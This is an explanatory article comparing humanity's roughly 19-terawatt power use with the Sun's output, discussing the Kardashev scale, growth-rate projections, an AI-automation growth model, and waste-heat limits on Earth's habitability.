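# Human power use and the Sun's output: how large the gap is and what stellar-scale engineering would need

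## How does human power use compare with the Sun's output?

Humanity uses energy from fuels, reactors, dams, turbines and solar panels at an average rate of about 19 terawatts, or 19 trillion watts. The Sun radiates about 3.83 × 10^26 watts, which is about 20 trillion times as much.

Scientists have taken an interest in this gap since about 1960, when the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a long-lived civilisation might surround its star with orbiting collectors and live on the light. In 1964 the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted hypothetical civilisations into three types by the power they use, with a Type II civilisation using the whole output of a star. Both men were thinking about how astronomers might find intelligent life elsewhere. Other writers have since applied the same ideas to humanity's future, asking how much power people could one day command, what they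 would have to build to get it, and whether they could send ships to other stars and settle there. Kardashev's terms are also used outside scientific journals. According to Scientific American's *What is the Kardashev scale, and can we climb it?*, Elon Musk has said more than once that he wants humans to become at least a Type II civilisation.

Astronomers know the Sun's power output to better than 0.1 per cent. Estimates of human power use are less precise and depend on what is counted.

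### From a year's energy to 19 terawatts

Energy is an amount, measured in joules. Power is the rate at which something uses or gives off energy, measured in watts (joules per second). A 2,000-watt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 360,000 joules. Statisticians usually report the world's energy use as a yearly total in exajoules (one exajoule, or EJ, is 10^18 joules), while astronomers report a star's output as a power. Comparing the two requires converting the yearly total to watts.

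Yearly human energy use is usually measured as total energy supply, which is all the energy that enters the human economy, before engines, power stations and wires lose some of it. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports a total energy supply of just over 600 EJ for 2025, the first year above that level. Rigzone's *Which Country is the World's Biggest Energy Supplier?*, a trade-press article on the same data, gives the figure as 600.31 EJ. Oil provided 201 EJ, coal 166, natural gas 151, nuclear power 31, hydro-electricity 16 and other renewables 35.

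A year of 365 days has 31,536,000 seconds, or about 3.15 × 10^7. So:

600.31 × 10^18 joules ÷ 3.1536 × 10^7 seconds = 1.90 × 10^13 watts = 19.0 terawatts

Averaged over a year, human power use comes to about 2,350 watts for each of the world's 8.1 billion people, as if everyone kept an electric kettle boiling all the time. A resting human body uses roughly 100 watts, so each person's share is more than twenty times that.

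### The Sun's output

The Sun's total power output, or solar luminosity, is 3.83 × 10^26 watts. Nobody can measure it directly, because sunlight leaves in every direction and instruments sit in only a few places. Astronomers calculate it from satellite measurements, which show that 1,361 watts of sunlight cross each square metre at the Earth's average distance from the Sun, 149.6 million kilometres. The Sun shines almost equally in all directions, so they multiply 1,361 watts by the area of a sphere around the Sun with that radius, 2.81 × 10^23 square metres.

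Prša, Harmanec and colleagues (2016), in *Nominal values for selected solar and planetary quantities*, set out the standard figures that the International Astronomical Union adopted in 2015. Their best estimate of the Sun's luminosity is 3.8275 × 10^26 watts, with an uncertainty of 1.4 × 10^23 watts. The union rounds the estimate to 3.828 × 10^26 so that everyone converts with the same number. The uncertainty alone is about seven billion times the power humanity uses. The Sun's output also varies by about 0.08 per cent, which is some sixteen billion times human power use.

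Now the division:

3.828 × 10^26 watts ÷ 1.90 × 10^13 watts ≈ 2.0 × 10^13

or twenty trillion. The number is hard to picture, and time helps more than multiplication does. The Sun gives off as much energy as humanity used in the whole of 2025 in about 1.6 microseconds. One second of sunlight, all of it, would cover human use at the 2025 rate for some 640,000 years, roughly twice as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

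Human energy use and the Sun's output can also be compared by mass, since energy has a mass equivalent given by Einstein's E = mc². The Sun loses about 4.3 million tonnes every second as it shines. The mass equivalent of all the energy humanity used in 2025 is under seven tonnes.

### The part that reaches the Earth

Almost none of this light reaches the Earth. The planet intercepts as much sunlight as a flat disc of the same radius facing the Sun, so the intercepted power is the area of that disc times 1,361 watts per square metre. With the equatorial radius of 6,378 kilometres that Prša and colleagues list, the disc covers 1.28 × 10^14 square metres and the intercepted power is 1.74 × 10^17 watts. This is the power at the top of the atmosphere, before clouds, ice and air reflect some of it back to space.

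The Earth intercepts 1.74 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, which is one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Humanity uses about one part in 9,100 of this intercepted power, so the planet receives as much energy in just under an hour as people use in a year.

| | Power (watts) | Multiple of human use | Time to deliver humanity's 2025 energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, 2025 | 1.90 × 10^13 | 1 | 1 year |
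| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.74 × 10^17 | 9,100 | 58 minutes |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.83 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^13 | 1.6 microseconds |

The Earth receives about nine thousand times as much power from sunlight as humans use, and the Sun emits 2.2 billion times as much power as the Earth receives. A civilisation that used all the sunlight falling on the Earth would still leave 99.99999995 per cent of the Sun's output unused.

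By geological standards, however, 19 terawatts is not small. In a review of Kardashev's ideas, Ćirković (2016) puts human power use in 2012 at 17.7 terawatts and notes that this roughly equaled the heat production of the Earth's interior.

### How much the accounting matters

The 19-terawatt figure depends on several choices that official bodies make differently. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) gives a 2025 total of 655 EJ, or 20.8 terawatts. That is 55 EJ more than the Energy Institute's total, a difference larger than five years of growth at the 2025 pace.

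Most of the disagreement is over renewables. The IEA counts 101 EJ from them, while the Energy Institute's data show about 52 EJ from hydroelectricity and other renewables together. The difference is most likely solid fuel such as wood and waste. The Energy Institute covers only commercially traded fuels and modern renewables that generate electricity, according to Rigzone, and much of the world's firewood is never sold.

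The totals also depend on where energy is measured. Both kinds of total count coal, oil and gas by the heat in the fuel, but the Energy Institute counts solar and wind by the electricity they produce. A unit of electricity from a coal plant therefore adds two or three times as much to its total as the same unit from a solar farm. According to Evans and Nam (2026) in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy*, the Energy Institute used to credit wind and solar with the fossil fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, but it dropped this "substitution method" in 2025. Using that method with an assumed power station efficiency of 40 per cent would add roughly 50 EJ to the Energy Institute's 2025 total and bring it close to the IEA's.

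One can also argue that the losses should not count. By Evans and Nam's figures, about two-thirds of primary energy turns into waste heat before it moves a car or warms a room. Counting only useful energy would cut 19 terawatts to a little over 6.

The narrowest common measure of human power use is electricity alone. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts world consumption at 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average power of about 3.3 terawatts. This understates how much of the energy system serves electricity. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, estimates that each unit of electricity that reached a user in 2025 took 2.3 units of primary energy to make and deliver. At that rate, the 3.3 terawatts drew on about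 7.5 terawatts of primary energy supply, two-fifths of the total.

| What is counted, 2025 | Yearly amount | Average power | Sun's output ÷ human use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All energy, IEA | 655 EJ | 20.8 TW | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| All energy, Energy Institute | 600 EJ | 19.0 TW | 2.0 × 10^13 |
| Energy Institute total less two-thirds lost as heat | 200 EJ | 6.3 TW | 6.0 × 10^13 |
| Electricity alone, IEA | 28,600 TWh (103 EJ) | 3.3 TW | 1.2 × 10^14 |

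The ratio changes by a little more than a factor of six from the top row to the bottom. That difference matters a good deal in planning a power grid, but it is small compared with a gap of thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Part of the sixfold spread arises because the bottom row compares electricity with unconverted sunlight. Collectors around the Sun would lose energy too. If they turned a fifth of the light into electricity, about what an ordinary solar panel manages, the Sun could supply about 7.7 × 10^25 watts of electricity. Dividing that by 3.3 terawatts gives about 2.3 × 10^13, which is close to the ratio of the Sun's total output to total human power use.

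Neither total includes the food that people eat, which would add about 0.8 terawatts at 100 watts per person. Both also leave out the sunlight that falls on fields and grows the food, a far larger flow that arrives whether or not anyone plants a crop. Energy statisticians exclude this sunlight by convention, and the literature on stellar-scale power uses the same convention.

The United States used 93.8 exajoules of energy in 2025, or close to 8,800 watts for each of its roughly 340 million people. If all 8.1 billion people used power at that rate, the human total would rise to about 70 terawatts, and the Sun's output would still be more than five trillion times as large.

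### Kardashev's three types

Most discussions of this gap use the Kardashev scale, which now differs somewhat from what Kardashev wrote. Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, went back to the original 1964 paper, *Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, which is about radio. Kardashev wanted to know how powerful a transmitter on a distant world would have to be for the radio telescopes of the day to detect it if it broadcast in every direction. The power required was far beyond anything humans could put into a signal, so he classified civilisations by how much power they had available.

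Kardashev's Type I is a civilisation whose technology is "close to the level presently attained on the earth" and which uses 4 × 10^12 watts, his estimate for humanity at the time. A Type II civilisation can harness the energy of its own star, such as one that has built what he called a "Dyson sphere", and uses 4 × 10^26 watts. A Type III civilisation has energy on the scale of its galaxy, 4 × 10^37 watts. Nielsen notes that in this scheme Type II and III civilisations transmit, while Type I civilisations, such as humanity, listen.

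By Kardashev's original definition, humanity was already Type I when he proposed the scale, and it now uses nearly five times the power he assigned to that type. Nielsen pointed out in 2014 that humanity was Type I, contrary to the many earlier writers who had said it had not yet reached that level.

The familiar claim that humanity falls short of Type I comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *The Cosmic Connection* (1973), he complained that the types were too far apart to be useful, "a factor of about ten billion in each instance", and proposed decimal steps between them. Type 1.0 would have 10^16 watts for interstellar communication, Type 1.1 would have 10^17, and so on. He put the humanity of 1973 at "something like Type 0.7". Sagan's factor of ten billion fits his own round numbers better than it fits Kardashev's, whose Types I and II differ by a factor of a hundred trillion. In effect,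 Sagan raised the threshold for Type I by a factor of 2,500, which left humanity below it.

Scientific American gives the definition that has since become popular, in which a Type I civilisation can use all the energy available on its planet, usually simplified as all the starlight that reaches it. For the Earth that would be 1.74 × 10^17 watts, seventeen times Sagan's figure. According to Gurses, the earliest known instance of this definition dates from 1994.

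Depending on the definition, "Type I civilisation" can mean a level of power use that humanity passed in the 1960s, one 525 times as high as today's, or one 9,100 times as high. The values used for Type II are closer together, with 10^26 watts, the Sun's actual 3.83 × 10^26 and Kardashev's 4 × 10^26 all within a factor of four. The Sun is still the standard, though, and Ćirković observes that most stars in the Milky Way are dimmer.

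### The formula, and what a score of 0.73 means

Later writers condensed Sagan's decimal steps into a formula that usually goes by his name:

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

Here P is the civilisation's power in watts, and log10 P is the power to which one must raise 10 to get P: 16 for 10^16, 26 for 10^26. Subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 makes 10^16 watts come out as 1 and 10^26 watts as 2. For humanity in 2025:

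log10 (1.90 × 10^13) = 13.28

K = (13.28 − 6) / 10 = 0.728, or about 0.73

The sunlight reaching the Earth gives K = 1.12, and the Sun's whole output gives K = 2.06.

Humanity's score of 0.73 on the Kardashev scale corresponds to about 0.2 per cent of the power of a Type 1.0 civilisation. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, a paper on how much computing each type of civilisation could power, says that humanity has travelled "roughly three-quarters of the way" from a pre-industrial baseline to the energy budget of a planet. Sharma also gives the remaining distance as a factor of about 500. Both statements follow from the same formula, but only the factor of 500 shows how much more power humanity would need.

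The mismatch arises because each 0.1 increase in the score represents a tenfold increase in power. The step from 0.6 to 0.7 took humanity from 1 terawatt to 10, an addition of 9 terawatts. The equal-sized step from 0.9 to 1.0 would add 9,000 terawatts. Humanity's power use has grown almost fivefold since Kardashev wrote, but its score has risen only from 0.66 to 0.73.

The scale's zero point also makes the present score look more impressive than it is. K = 0 corresponds to a million watts, about the heat given off by ten thousand resting people and far less than any pre-industrial world economy used. The billion or so people alive around 1800 would have scored 0.5 on their metabolism alone. Industrial civilisation has added a little over 0.2 to that.

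Small differences in K can therefore mean large differences in power. Counting only electricity instead of all energy cuts the power figure by a factor of about six, but lowers K only from 0.73 to 0.65. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways astronomers might detect other civilisations, reports that slightly different definitions of K in the literature put present-day humanity anywhere from 0.55 to 0.76. Under Sagan's formula, that range would correspond to a more than hundredfold difference in power.

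A linear scale shows the gaps more clearly. If one millimetre represents all the power humanity used in 2025, Sagan's Type 1.0 is about half a metre away and the sunlight reaching the Earth is about nine metres away. The Sun's output is twenty million kilometres away, some fifty times the distance to the Moon.

The logarithmic score K measures distance fairly only if power use grows by the same percentage every year, because K then rises by the same amount every year. Under that assumption, humanity would need about five times as long to reach the Sun's output, which is 1.33 higher on the scale, as to reach Type 1.0, which is 0.27 higher. Someone who expects steady percentage growth can therefore read humanity's score of 0.73 as a measure of progress. For anyone who doubts that such growth can last, the ratio of twenty trillion is the safer number to use.

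## How long would growth take to close the gap?

If human power use grew by the same percentage every year, it would double at regular intervals, and it would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output. The time this takes depends on the growth rate. Power use that starts at P₀ watts and grows by a fraction g each year reaches P₀ × (1 + g)^t watts after t years. Setting this equal to the solar luminosity, L, and solving for t gives:

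t = ln(L / P₀) / ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and L / P₀ is the ratio of 2.0 × 10^13 between the Sun's output and human use. Its natural logarithm is 30.63. By the Energy Institute's data, which Evans and Nam summarise, world energy supply grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025. At that rate:

t = 30.63 / ln(1.017) = 30.63 / 0.01686 ≈ 1,820 years

Putting 2 in place of the ratio gives the doubling time, which is 41 years.

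The table applies the formula to five growth rates. Kardashev assumed 1 per cent a year, and the IEA puts growth in 2025 at 1.3 per cent. The physicist Tom Murphy uses 2.3 per cent because it gives roughly a tenfold increase every century. In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on his blog Do the Math, he calculates that US energy use has grown by 2.9 per cent a year since 1650.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Years to 10^16 watts (Sagan's Type 1.0) | Years to all the sunlight reaching the Earth | Years to the Sun's whole output |
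|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 70 years | 630 | 920 | 3,080 |
| 1.3% | 54 years | 485 | 710 | 2,370 |
| 1.7% | 41 years | 370 | 540 | 1,820 |
| 2.3% | 30 years | 275 | 400 | 1,350 |
| 2.9% | 24 years | 220 | 320 | 1,070 |

The date when growth would close the gap depends far more on the growth rate than on how much power people use today. Doubling or halving today's figure would move the date by one doubling time, and the disagreement over whether people used 19.0 or 20.8 terawatts in 2025 shifts it by only about five years at 1.7 per cent growth. Raising the growth rate from 1.7 to 1.8 per cent brings the date forward by a century, and the difference between the two official growth figures for 2025 shifts it by about 550 years.

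Most of the growth in watts would come near the end. At 1.7 per cent a year, humanity would use less than 1 per cent of the Sun's output for the first 1,540 of the 1,820 years, and would reach half of it only 41 years before using all of it.

Electricity use is also a poor basis for extrapolation, because it is only part of total energy use. It grew by 3 per cent in 2025, and at that rate it would rise from 3.3 terawatts to the Sun's output in about 1,100 years, seven centuries before total energy use would at 1.7 per cent. But on these figures electricity would overtake total energy use in about 140 years, so its growth would have to slow long before then.

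### Two centuries of growth

Humanity used about 0.64 terawatts in 1800 and has doubled its power use fewer than five times since.

| Period | Power at start (TW) | Power at end (TW) | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1900 | 0.64 | 1.4 | 0.8% |
| 1900–1965 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 1.9% |
| 1965–2000 | 4.9 | 13 | 2.8% |
| 2000–2015 | 13 | 17 | 1.8% |

Over the whole period growth averaged about 1.5 per cent a year, a rate that would close the gap in roughly 2,000 years. The rate rose until the late twentieth century and has fallen since. The IEA puts growth in 2025 at 1.3 per cent, just below its average for the previous decade.

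Kardashev intended his growth rate of 1 per cent a year to be cautious. Starting from 4 × 10^12 watts in 1964, he calculated that humanity would become a Type II civilisation in 3,200 years and a Type III in 5,800. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) points out that his paper also quotes a forecast of 3 to 4 per cent a year for the following sixty years. Neither forecast matched actual growth. From Kardashev's starting point, power use would have reached about 7 terawatts in 2025 at 1 per cent a year, and between 24 and 44 terawatts at 3 to 4 per cent.

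Gurovich tested the 1 per cent rate against world energy data for 1965 to 2024 and rejected it. The best-fitting exponential grows by 2.01 per cent a year, but a straight line that adds 0.244 terawatts a year fits statistically just as well. The exponential reaches the Sun's output around the year 3550, while the straight line takes 1.6 × 10^15 years, more than a hundred thousand times the age of the universe. Gurovich also rules out the exponential, arguing that waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable first, and suggests that this limit is why astronomers have found no Dyson swarms around other stars.

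That conclusion extrapolates far beyond the data. World energy use doubled only twice between 1965 and 2024, which is too little to show what the next 44 doublings would look like. The straight line in particular describes sixty years of growth, and there is no reason to expect the world to keep adding 0.244 terawatts a year for longer than the Sun will last.

However, the data contain evidence of a slowdown. Power use in Gurovich's series rises from 4.95 to 20.16 terawatts, an average of 2.4 per cent a year, but the best-fitting exponential grows by only 2.0 per cent a year because growth was faster in the early decades. An increase of 0.244 terawatts a year was growth of nearly 5 per cent in 1965 but is only 1.2 per cent now, close to what the IEA reports.

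### Forecasts for Type I

*Avoiding the Great Filter* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) makes a more careful forecast by treating each energy source separately, and predicts that humanity will reach Sagan's Type 1.0, or 10^16 watts, in 2371. An earlier study got 2347 by extending a simple exponential, a method that Jiang, Feng and colleagues thought too simple and somewhat optimistic.

Jiang and colleagues assumed that fossil fuel use grows until 2030 and then falls to 1 per cent of its peak by 2050, in line with international targets for carbon dioxide. The yearly cut starts at about 2 per cent and rises to 39 per cent. They assumed that renewables keep growing at 2.17 per cent a year, their average since 1971. Nuclear power was harder to judge, because its growth had averaged 7.53 per cent a year since 1971 but only 0.55 per cent a year between 1998 and 2017. They used 2.47 per cent, from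 the IEA's most favourable scenario.

The fossil fuel phase-out accounts for most of the difference between their date and a plain extrapolation. If the whole 2018 energy supply of 19 terawatts kept growing at 2.17 to 2.47 per cent a year, humanity would reach 10^16 watts between about 2275 and 2310. But nuclear power and renewables supplied only about a fifth of that energy. Once fossil fuels are gone, growth has to start again from that fifth, which adds a little over two doublings, or about 70 years.

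At those rates, nuclear power and renewables would supply only about 7 terawatts in 2050, well under half of what humanity uses now. Jiang and colleagues accept that progress up the Kardashev scale could stall or reverse for a while. Since they wrote, every fossil fuel has reached a new record, and coal, oil and gas still made up 86 per cent of energy supply in 2025, according to Evans and Nam. But wind and solar grew by 18 per cent that year, much faster than in the model.

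The model also contains no limit that applies after 2050. Both remaining sources then grow exponentially for more than three centuries, so 2371 is still an extrapolation, though from a lower starting point.

In *From Earthbound to Stars* (2025), Jonathan Jiang and Prithwis Das, who had both worked on the 2022 paper, moved the Type I date up to about 2271 and suggested that humanity might reach Type II between 3200 and 3500. Their table of simulation results gives little reason to trust the 2271 date. With nuclear power growing by 1.57 per cent a year, humanity reaches 10^16 watts in 2636 but reaches a threshold twenty times as high in 2271, which is impossible. Jiang and Das attribute the earlier date to a higher average growth rate, but the rate in the table is the same for both.

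Their Type II dates are equivalent to steady growth of 2.1 to 2.6 per cent a year from now. They say they have no full theoretical basis for projecting the transition to Type II.

### Why growth might stop early

Murphy extrapolates exponential growth in power use to show that it cannot continue. According to UC San Diego's account, he starts from 18 terawatts and assumes a tenfold increase every century. After 400 years, humanity would use more power than all the sunlight reaching the Earth provides, and after 1,300 years, more than the Sun's entire output.

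New energy supplies would prolong growth for surprisingly little time. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it. According to Do the Math, collecting that light as well would add 16 years of growth at 2.3 per cent a year. Using the output of a hundred billion stars, roughly the number in the Milky Way, instead of one would add about 1,100 years.

Murphy deliberately ignored practical matters such as population levelling off. After a reader pointed out that American energy use had clearly dropped below the exponential in recent decades, he tried a logistic curve in a follow-up on Do the Math. A logistic curve grows exponentially at first and then flattens.

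If the population stayed at 8.1 billion, closing the gap would give every person about 4.7 × 10^16 watts, some 2,500 times what all of humanity uses today. Raising everyone to the present American level would take fewer than two of the roughly 44 doublings needed, and it is hard to say what people would do with the power from the rest.

In *Galactic scale energy Part 2* (2011) and a 2022 article in *Nature Physics*, Murphy extended the argument from energy to the economy. If energy use levelled off while the economy kept growing by 2.3 per cent a year, each joule would have to yield about ten times as much output after one century and a hundred times as much after two. Spending on energy would shrink to a negligible share of the economy. Murphy finds this implausible because energy would still be limited in supply and everything else would still depend on it. If it became that cheap, a few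 buyers could take all of it. He concludes that economic growth must end too.

Economists usually reply that GDP measures value, which need not rise as fast as energy use. A better medicine or computer program can be worth more than the old one without taking more energy to make. Some evidence supports this. The IEA lists faster efficiency improvements among the reasons energy demand grew more slowly in 2025, and Brian Koberlein, an astrophysicist, notes that low-power computing has allowed technology to advance while energy use flattens or falls.

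Better conversion, however, can sustain only about 48 years of growth at 2.3 per cent. Conversion losses are now about two-thirds of primary energy, so eliminating all of them would triple the useful energy from the same supply. After that, output per joule can rise only if people shift to wanting things that take less useful energy to provide, and nobody knows how far that shift can go.

Whichever side of this dispute is right, ordinary growth in living standards gives little reason to expect the 44 more doublings in power use that would close the gap with the Sun. If the economists are right, people can keep getting richer without using more energy, which removes much of the reason to build stellar-scale power. If Murphy is right, energy use and the economy both level off.

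### Why growth might speed up

All these growth rates come from an economy in which people do much of the work. The number of workers grows slowly, and extra machines are of limited use without people to run them. If AI and robots could do everything workers do, growth would instead depend on how fast factories could build more factories. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made this case in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). In a series that begins with *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has since tried to calculate from economic data how fast this growth would be.

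Binder started with US input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He added how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then used these data to calculate how fast the economy could grow if all its output went into making more productive capacity. He replaced workers with humanoid robots costing $30,000 each for physical jobs and with data centres for mental work, assuming that one server with eight AI chips could do the mental work of more than a hundred people. He also doubled the equipment that mining needs, to allow for poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels, and added average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings.

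An economy like this would double in 14 months if factories ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, and in 9 months if they ran around the clock. Binder says this is in line with earlier estimates that assume full automation, including Davidson and Hadshar's. Letting people consume part of the output lengthens the doubling time to between 1.2 and 2.2 years. The model includes no improvement in technology apart from automation itself.

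| Assumption | Doubling time | Years to all the sunlight reaching the Earth | Years to the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested, factories run around the clock | 9 months | 10 | 32 |
| All output reinvested, emergency capacity | 14 months | 15 | 52 |
| People consume part, factories run around the clock | 1.2 years | 16 | 54 |
| People consume part, emergency capacity | 2.2 years | 29 | 96 |

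The last two columns assume that energy use and output grow at the same constant rate. They also leave out the start-up period. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder estimates that the first doubling of the whole economy would take about five years if nearly all of today's investment in physical capital went into the automated sector, and about twelve if only 0.1 per cent of GDP did.

The result depends most on the assumption of full automation. Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder argues that they are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, which he calls "a claim about technology rather than economics". That seems fair, but it also means that his model cannot show whether full automation will happen. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented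 that the analyses show that such an explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

Readers of Binder's first post raised two other objections. One was that advanced chip production, with its long lead times and complicated equipment, might limit growth in the rest of the economy. Binder doubted this because chips are a small part of the physical capital the economy would need, though he said he had not looked into it in detail. Another reader asked who would buy all the output, since people's wants do not double every year. Others answered that an arms race, or an attempt to remake the world to fit an ideology, could absorb any amount of production. Both are possible sources of demand, but they are very different from the ordinary consumer economy whose data Binder used.

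Robot production today is far too small to produce growth of this kind. Production of all types of robot doubles about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output of humanoids has been doubling every six months. The supply of high-precision reducers, which control a robot's joints, would cap that output at about 500,000 a year, a level the current trend would reach in two and a half years. Epoch AI expects the cap to rise as suppliers respond. People still build these robots, so their growth so far is weak evidence of how quickly robots could build one another.

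### Which limit comes first

An automated economy using today's methods would run short of oil first. Binder calculates that building the equipment for an economy four times the present size, two doublings away, would use up most of the remaining oil. Growth could continue on electricity, but more slowly at present costs. Metals are less of an obstacle. Over the first several doublings, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne as now, which would raise costs but not stop growth.

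Heat is a harder limit to avoid. Nearly all the energy people use turns into heat, whatever its source, and the Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space. After nine more doublings, humanity would use 10^16 watts, about 6 per cent of the sunlight reaching the planet, and after thirteen it would use as much power as all that sunlight supplies. Growth on the Earth's surface would therefore have to stop before the thirteenth doubling, probably well before. At 1.7 per cent a year, the ninth doubling is about 370 years away. In Binder's 14-month case, it would come in about eleven years.

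The other 31 doublings would have to happen in space. Binder's rates are for American industry, which has air to burn fuel in, rivers to cool its plants and ore already within reach of roads and ports. Builders in orbit or on an airless planet would have none of these. The 52 years in the table are therefore based on the assumption that factories in space could copy themselves as quickly as factories on Earth, and no one has yet built a factory that can copy itself.

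Once a civilisation uses the Sun's entire output, the speed of light limits further exponential growth. The next doubling would need the light of a second Sun, and the nearest star system is more than four light-years away, so an economy that doubled every year could not keep up that rate. Slower growth would reach the same limit later. On Kardashev's figures, growth of 1 per cent a year would take a civilisation from Type II to Type III in 2,600 years, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way.

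## Could a civilisation use stellar amounts of power on Earth?

If a civilisation released the Sun's whole output at the Earth's surface, each square metre would have to radiate about 750 billion watts. To do that, the surface would have to be at roughly 60,000 kelvin, ten times the temperature of the Sun's surface. (A kelvin is the same size as a Celsius degree, but the scale starts at absolute zero, so the Earth's average of 15 °C is 288 K.) Growth in power use on Earth would become a serious problem long before then, at around a thousand times today's level.

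### How the Earth gets rid of heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car engine turns petrol into motion and hot exhaust, and the motion warms the brakes, the tyres and the air. Light from a lamp warms the walls that absorb it, and a computer turns practically all its electricity into heat. Smelted metal stores a little energy for a while, and some radio waves and stray light escape to space, but these exceptions are small.

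A hot engine can pass its heat to air or water. A planet has only vacuum around it, so it has to radiate its heat away, mostly as infrared light. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate for an ideal emitter:

P = σAT⁴

Here P is the radiated power, A the surface area, T the temperature in kelvins and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per K⁴. Because of the fourth power, a planet whose temperature rises by 1 per cent radiates about 4 per cent more. A planet with an extra heat source therefore warms until it radiates as much as it receives.

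The Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc of its own radius, at 1,361 watts per square metre. Its surface has four times the area of that disc, so the average is 340 watts per square metre. Clouds, ice and ground reflect about 30 per cent, which leaves 238. An ideal emitter radiates that much at 255 K, or −18 °C. The ground is 33 K warmer because greenhouse gases absorb the infrared it emits, and most of the radiation that reaches space comes from colder air higher up.

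Waste heat adds a term, F, to the incoming side:

σT⁴ = 238 + F

### Ten, a hundred and a thousand times today's power

Human power use of 19 terawatts, spread over the Earth's 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, compare this with the 2.7 watts per square metre that human activity adds to the climate, mainly through greenhouse gases, which is about seventy times as much.

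Greenhouse gases warm the Earth much more than waste heat does because they accumulate. A fire heats the air once, but its carbon dioxide keeps trapping heat for centuries. The climate scientist Ken Caldeira calculates that within three to five months, a power plant's carbon dioxide heats the Earth more than its boiler does, according to AGU's *Greenhouse gas-caused warming felt in just months*.

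Waste heat matters more locally, because people use most of their energy on a small part of the planet. According to UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, it averages 0.39 watts per square metre over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe, or up to 40 per cent of the local effect of carbon dioxide.

Climate sensitivity is the number of degrees the surface warms for each extra watt of heat per square metre. In *Global Warming by Anthropogenic Heat, a Main Problem of Fusion Techniques*, Arnold (2016) lists values from 0.27, which follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law alone, to 0.8, the best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 2007. The higher value allows for feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour. Hansen, Sato and colleagues argue for 1.2 in *Global warming in the pipeline*.

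| Power use | Waste heat (W/m²) | Warming at 0.27 | Warming at 0.8 | Warming at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, 19 TW | 0.04 | 0.01 K | 0.03 K | 0.04 K |
| 10 times | 0.4 | 0.1 K | 0.3 K | 0.4 K |
| 100 times | 3.7 | 1 K | 3 K | 4.5 K |
| 1,000 times | 37 | 10 K | 30 K | 45 K |

At a hundred times today's power, waste heat would warm the planet about as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds roughly 4 watts per square metre. The last row is much less certain because feedbacks measured near today's climate may not hold after 10 K of warming. Only the 10 K figure, which leaves out feedbacks, has a firm basis.

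### When the planet stops being habitable

Balbi and Lingam ask how long a technological species could keep increasing its energy use on a planet like the Earth. They assume that energy use grows by a fixed percentage each year and that all of it becomes heat, then calculate the surface temperature from an energy balance like the one above. They use two thresholds: at about 6 K of warming the heat seriously harms the biosphere, and at about 42 K, when the surface reaches 57 °C, the planet starts to lose its liquid water. This happens well below the boiling point because, in such a warm and humid atmosphere, water vapour rises high enough for sunlight to split it, and the hydrogen escapes to space.

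They find that if energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, habitable conditions would end within about 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth, which for humanity was around 1800. The balance above gives similar figures. If the surface and the radiating layer warm in proportion, a rise of 6 K takes about 10^16 watts and a rise of 42 K about 9 × 10^16 watts. Growing at 1 per cent a year from the 0.64 terawatts of 1800, energy use would reach those levels after about 970 and 1,190 years. From today's 19 terawatts, it would take about 630 and 850 years.

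Another of their results looks wrong. They say a planet-bound civilisation could reach at most 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which is no more than 10^15 watts. That much power would add about 2 watts per square metre and warm the Earth by a degree or two, far less than either threshold. On the balance above, the thresholds correspond to scores of about 1.0 and 1.1. The most likely explanation is a mix-up of units.

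### Why earlier estimates differ

In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, von Hoerner (1975) thought that people could not warm the Earth by more than about 1 °C without severe changes to sea level, cloud and rain. He calculated that using 2.1 × 10^15 watts, 317 times the power use of his day, would cause that much warming. He also calculated that power use would reach that level in 82 years if it grew by 7 per cent a year, the rate in Western economies at the time. Had world power use grown at that rate since then, it would now be around 250 terawatts.

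In 2008 the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson estimated how long energy use could grow before it warmed the Earth by 3 °C, the limit he chose. Arnold reports his answer as about 280 years if non-renewable energy use grows by 2 per cent a year. In a slower scenario quoted in Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*, poor countries catch up with rich ones by the mid-22nd century, and energy use then grows by 1 per cent a year everywhere. Warming reaches 3 °C in about 320 years and 10 °C in about 450.

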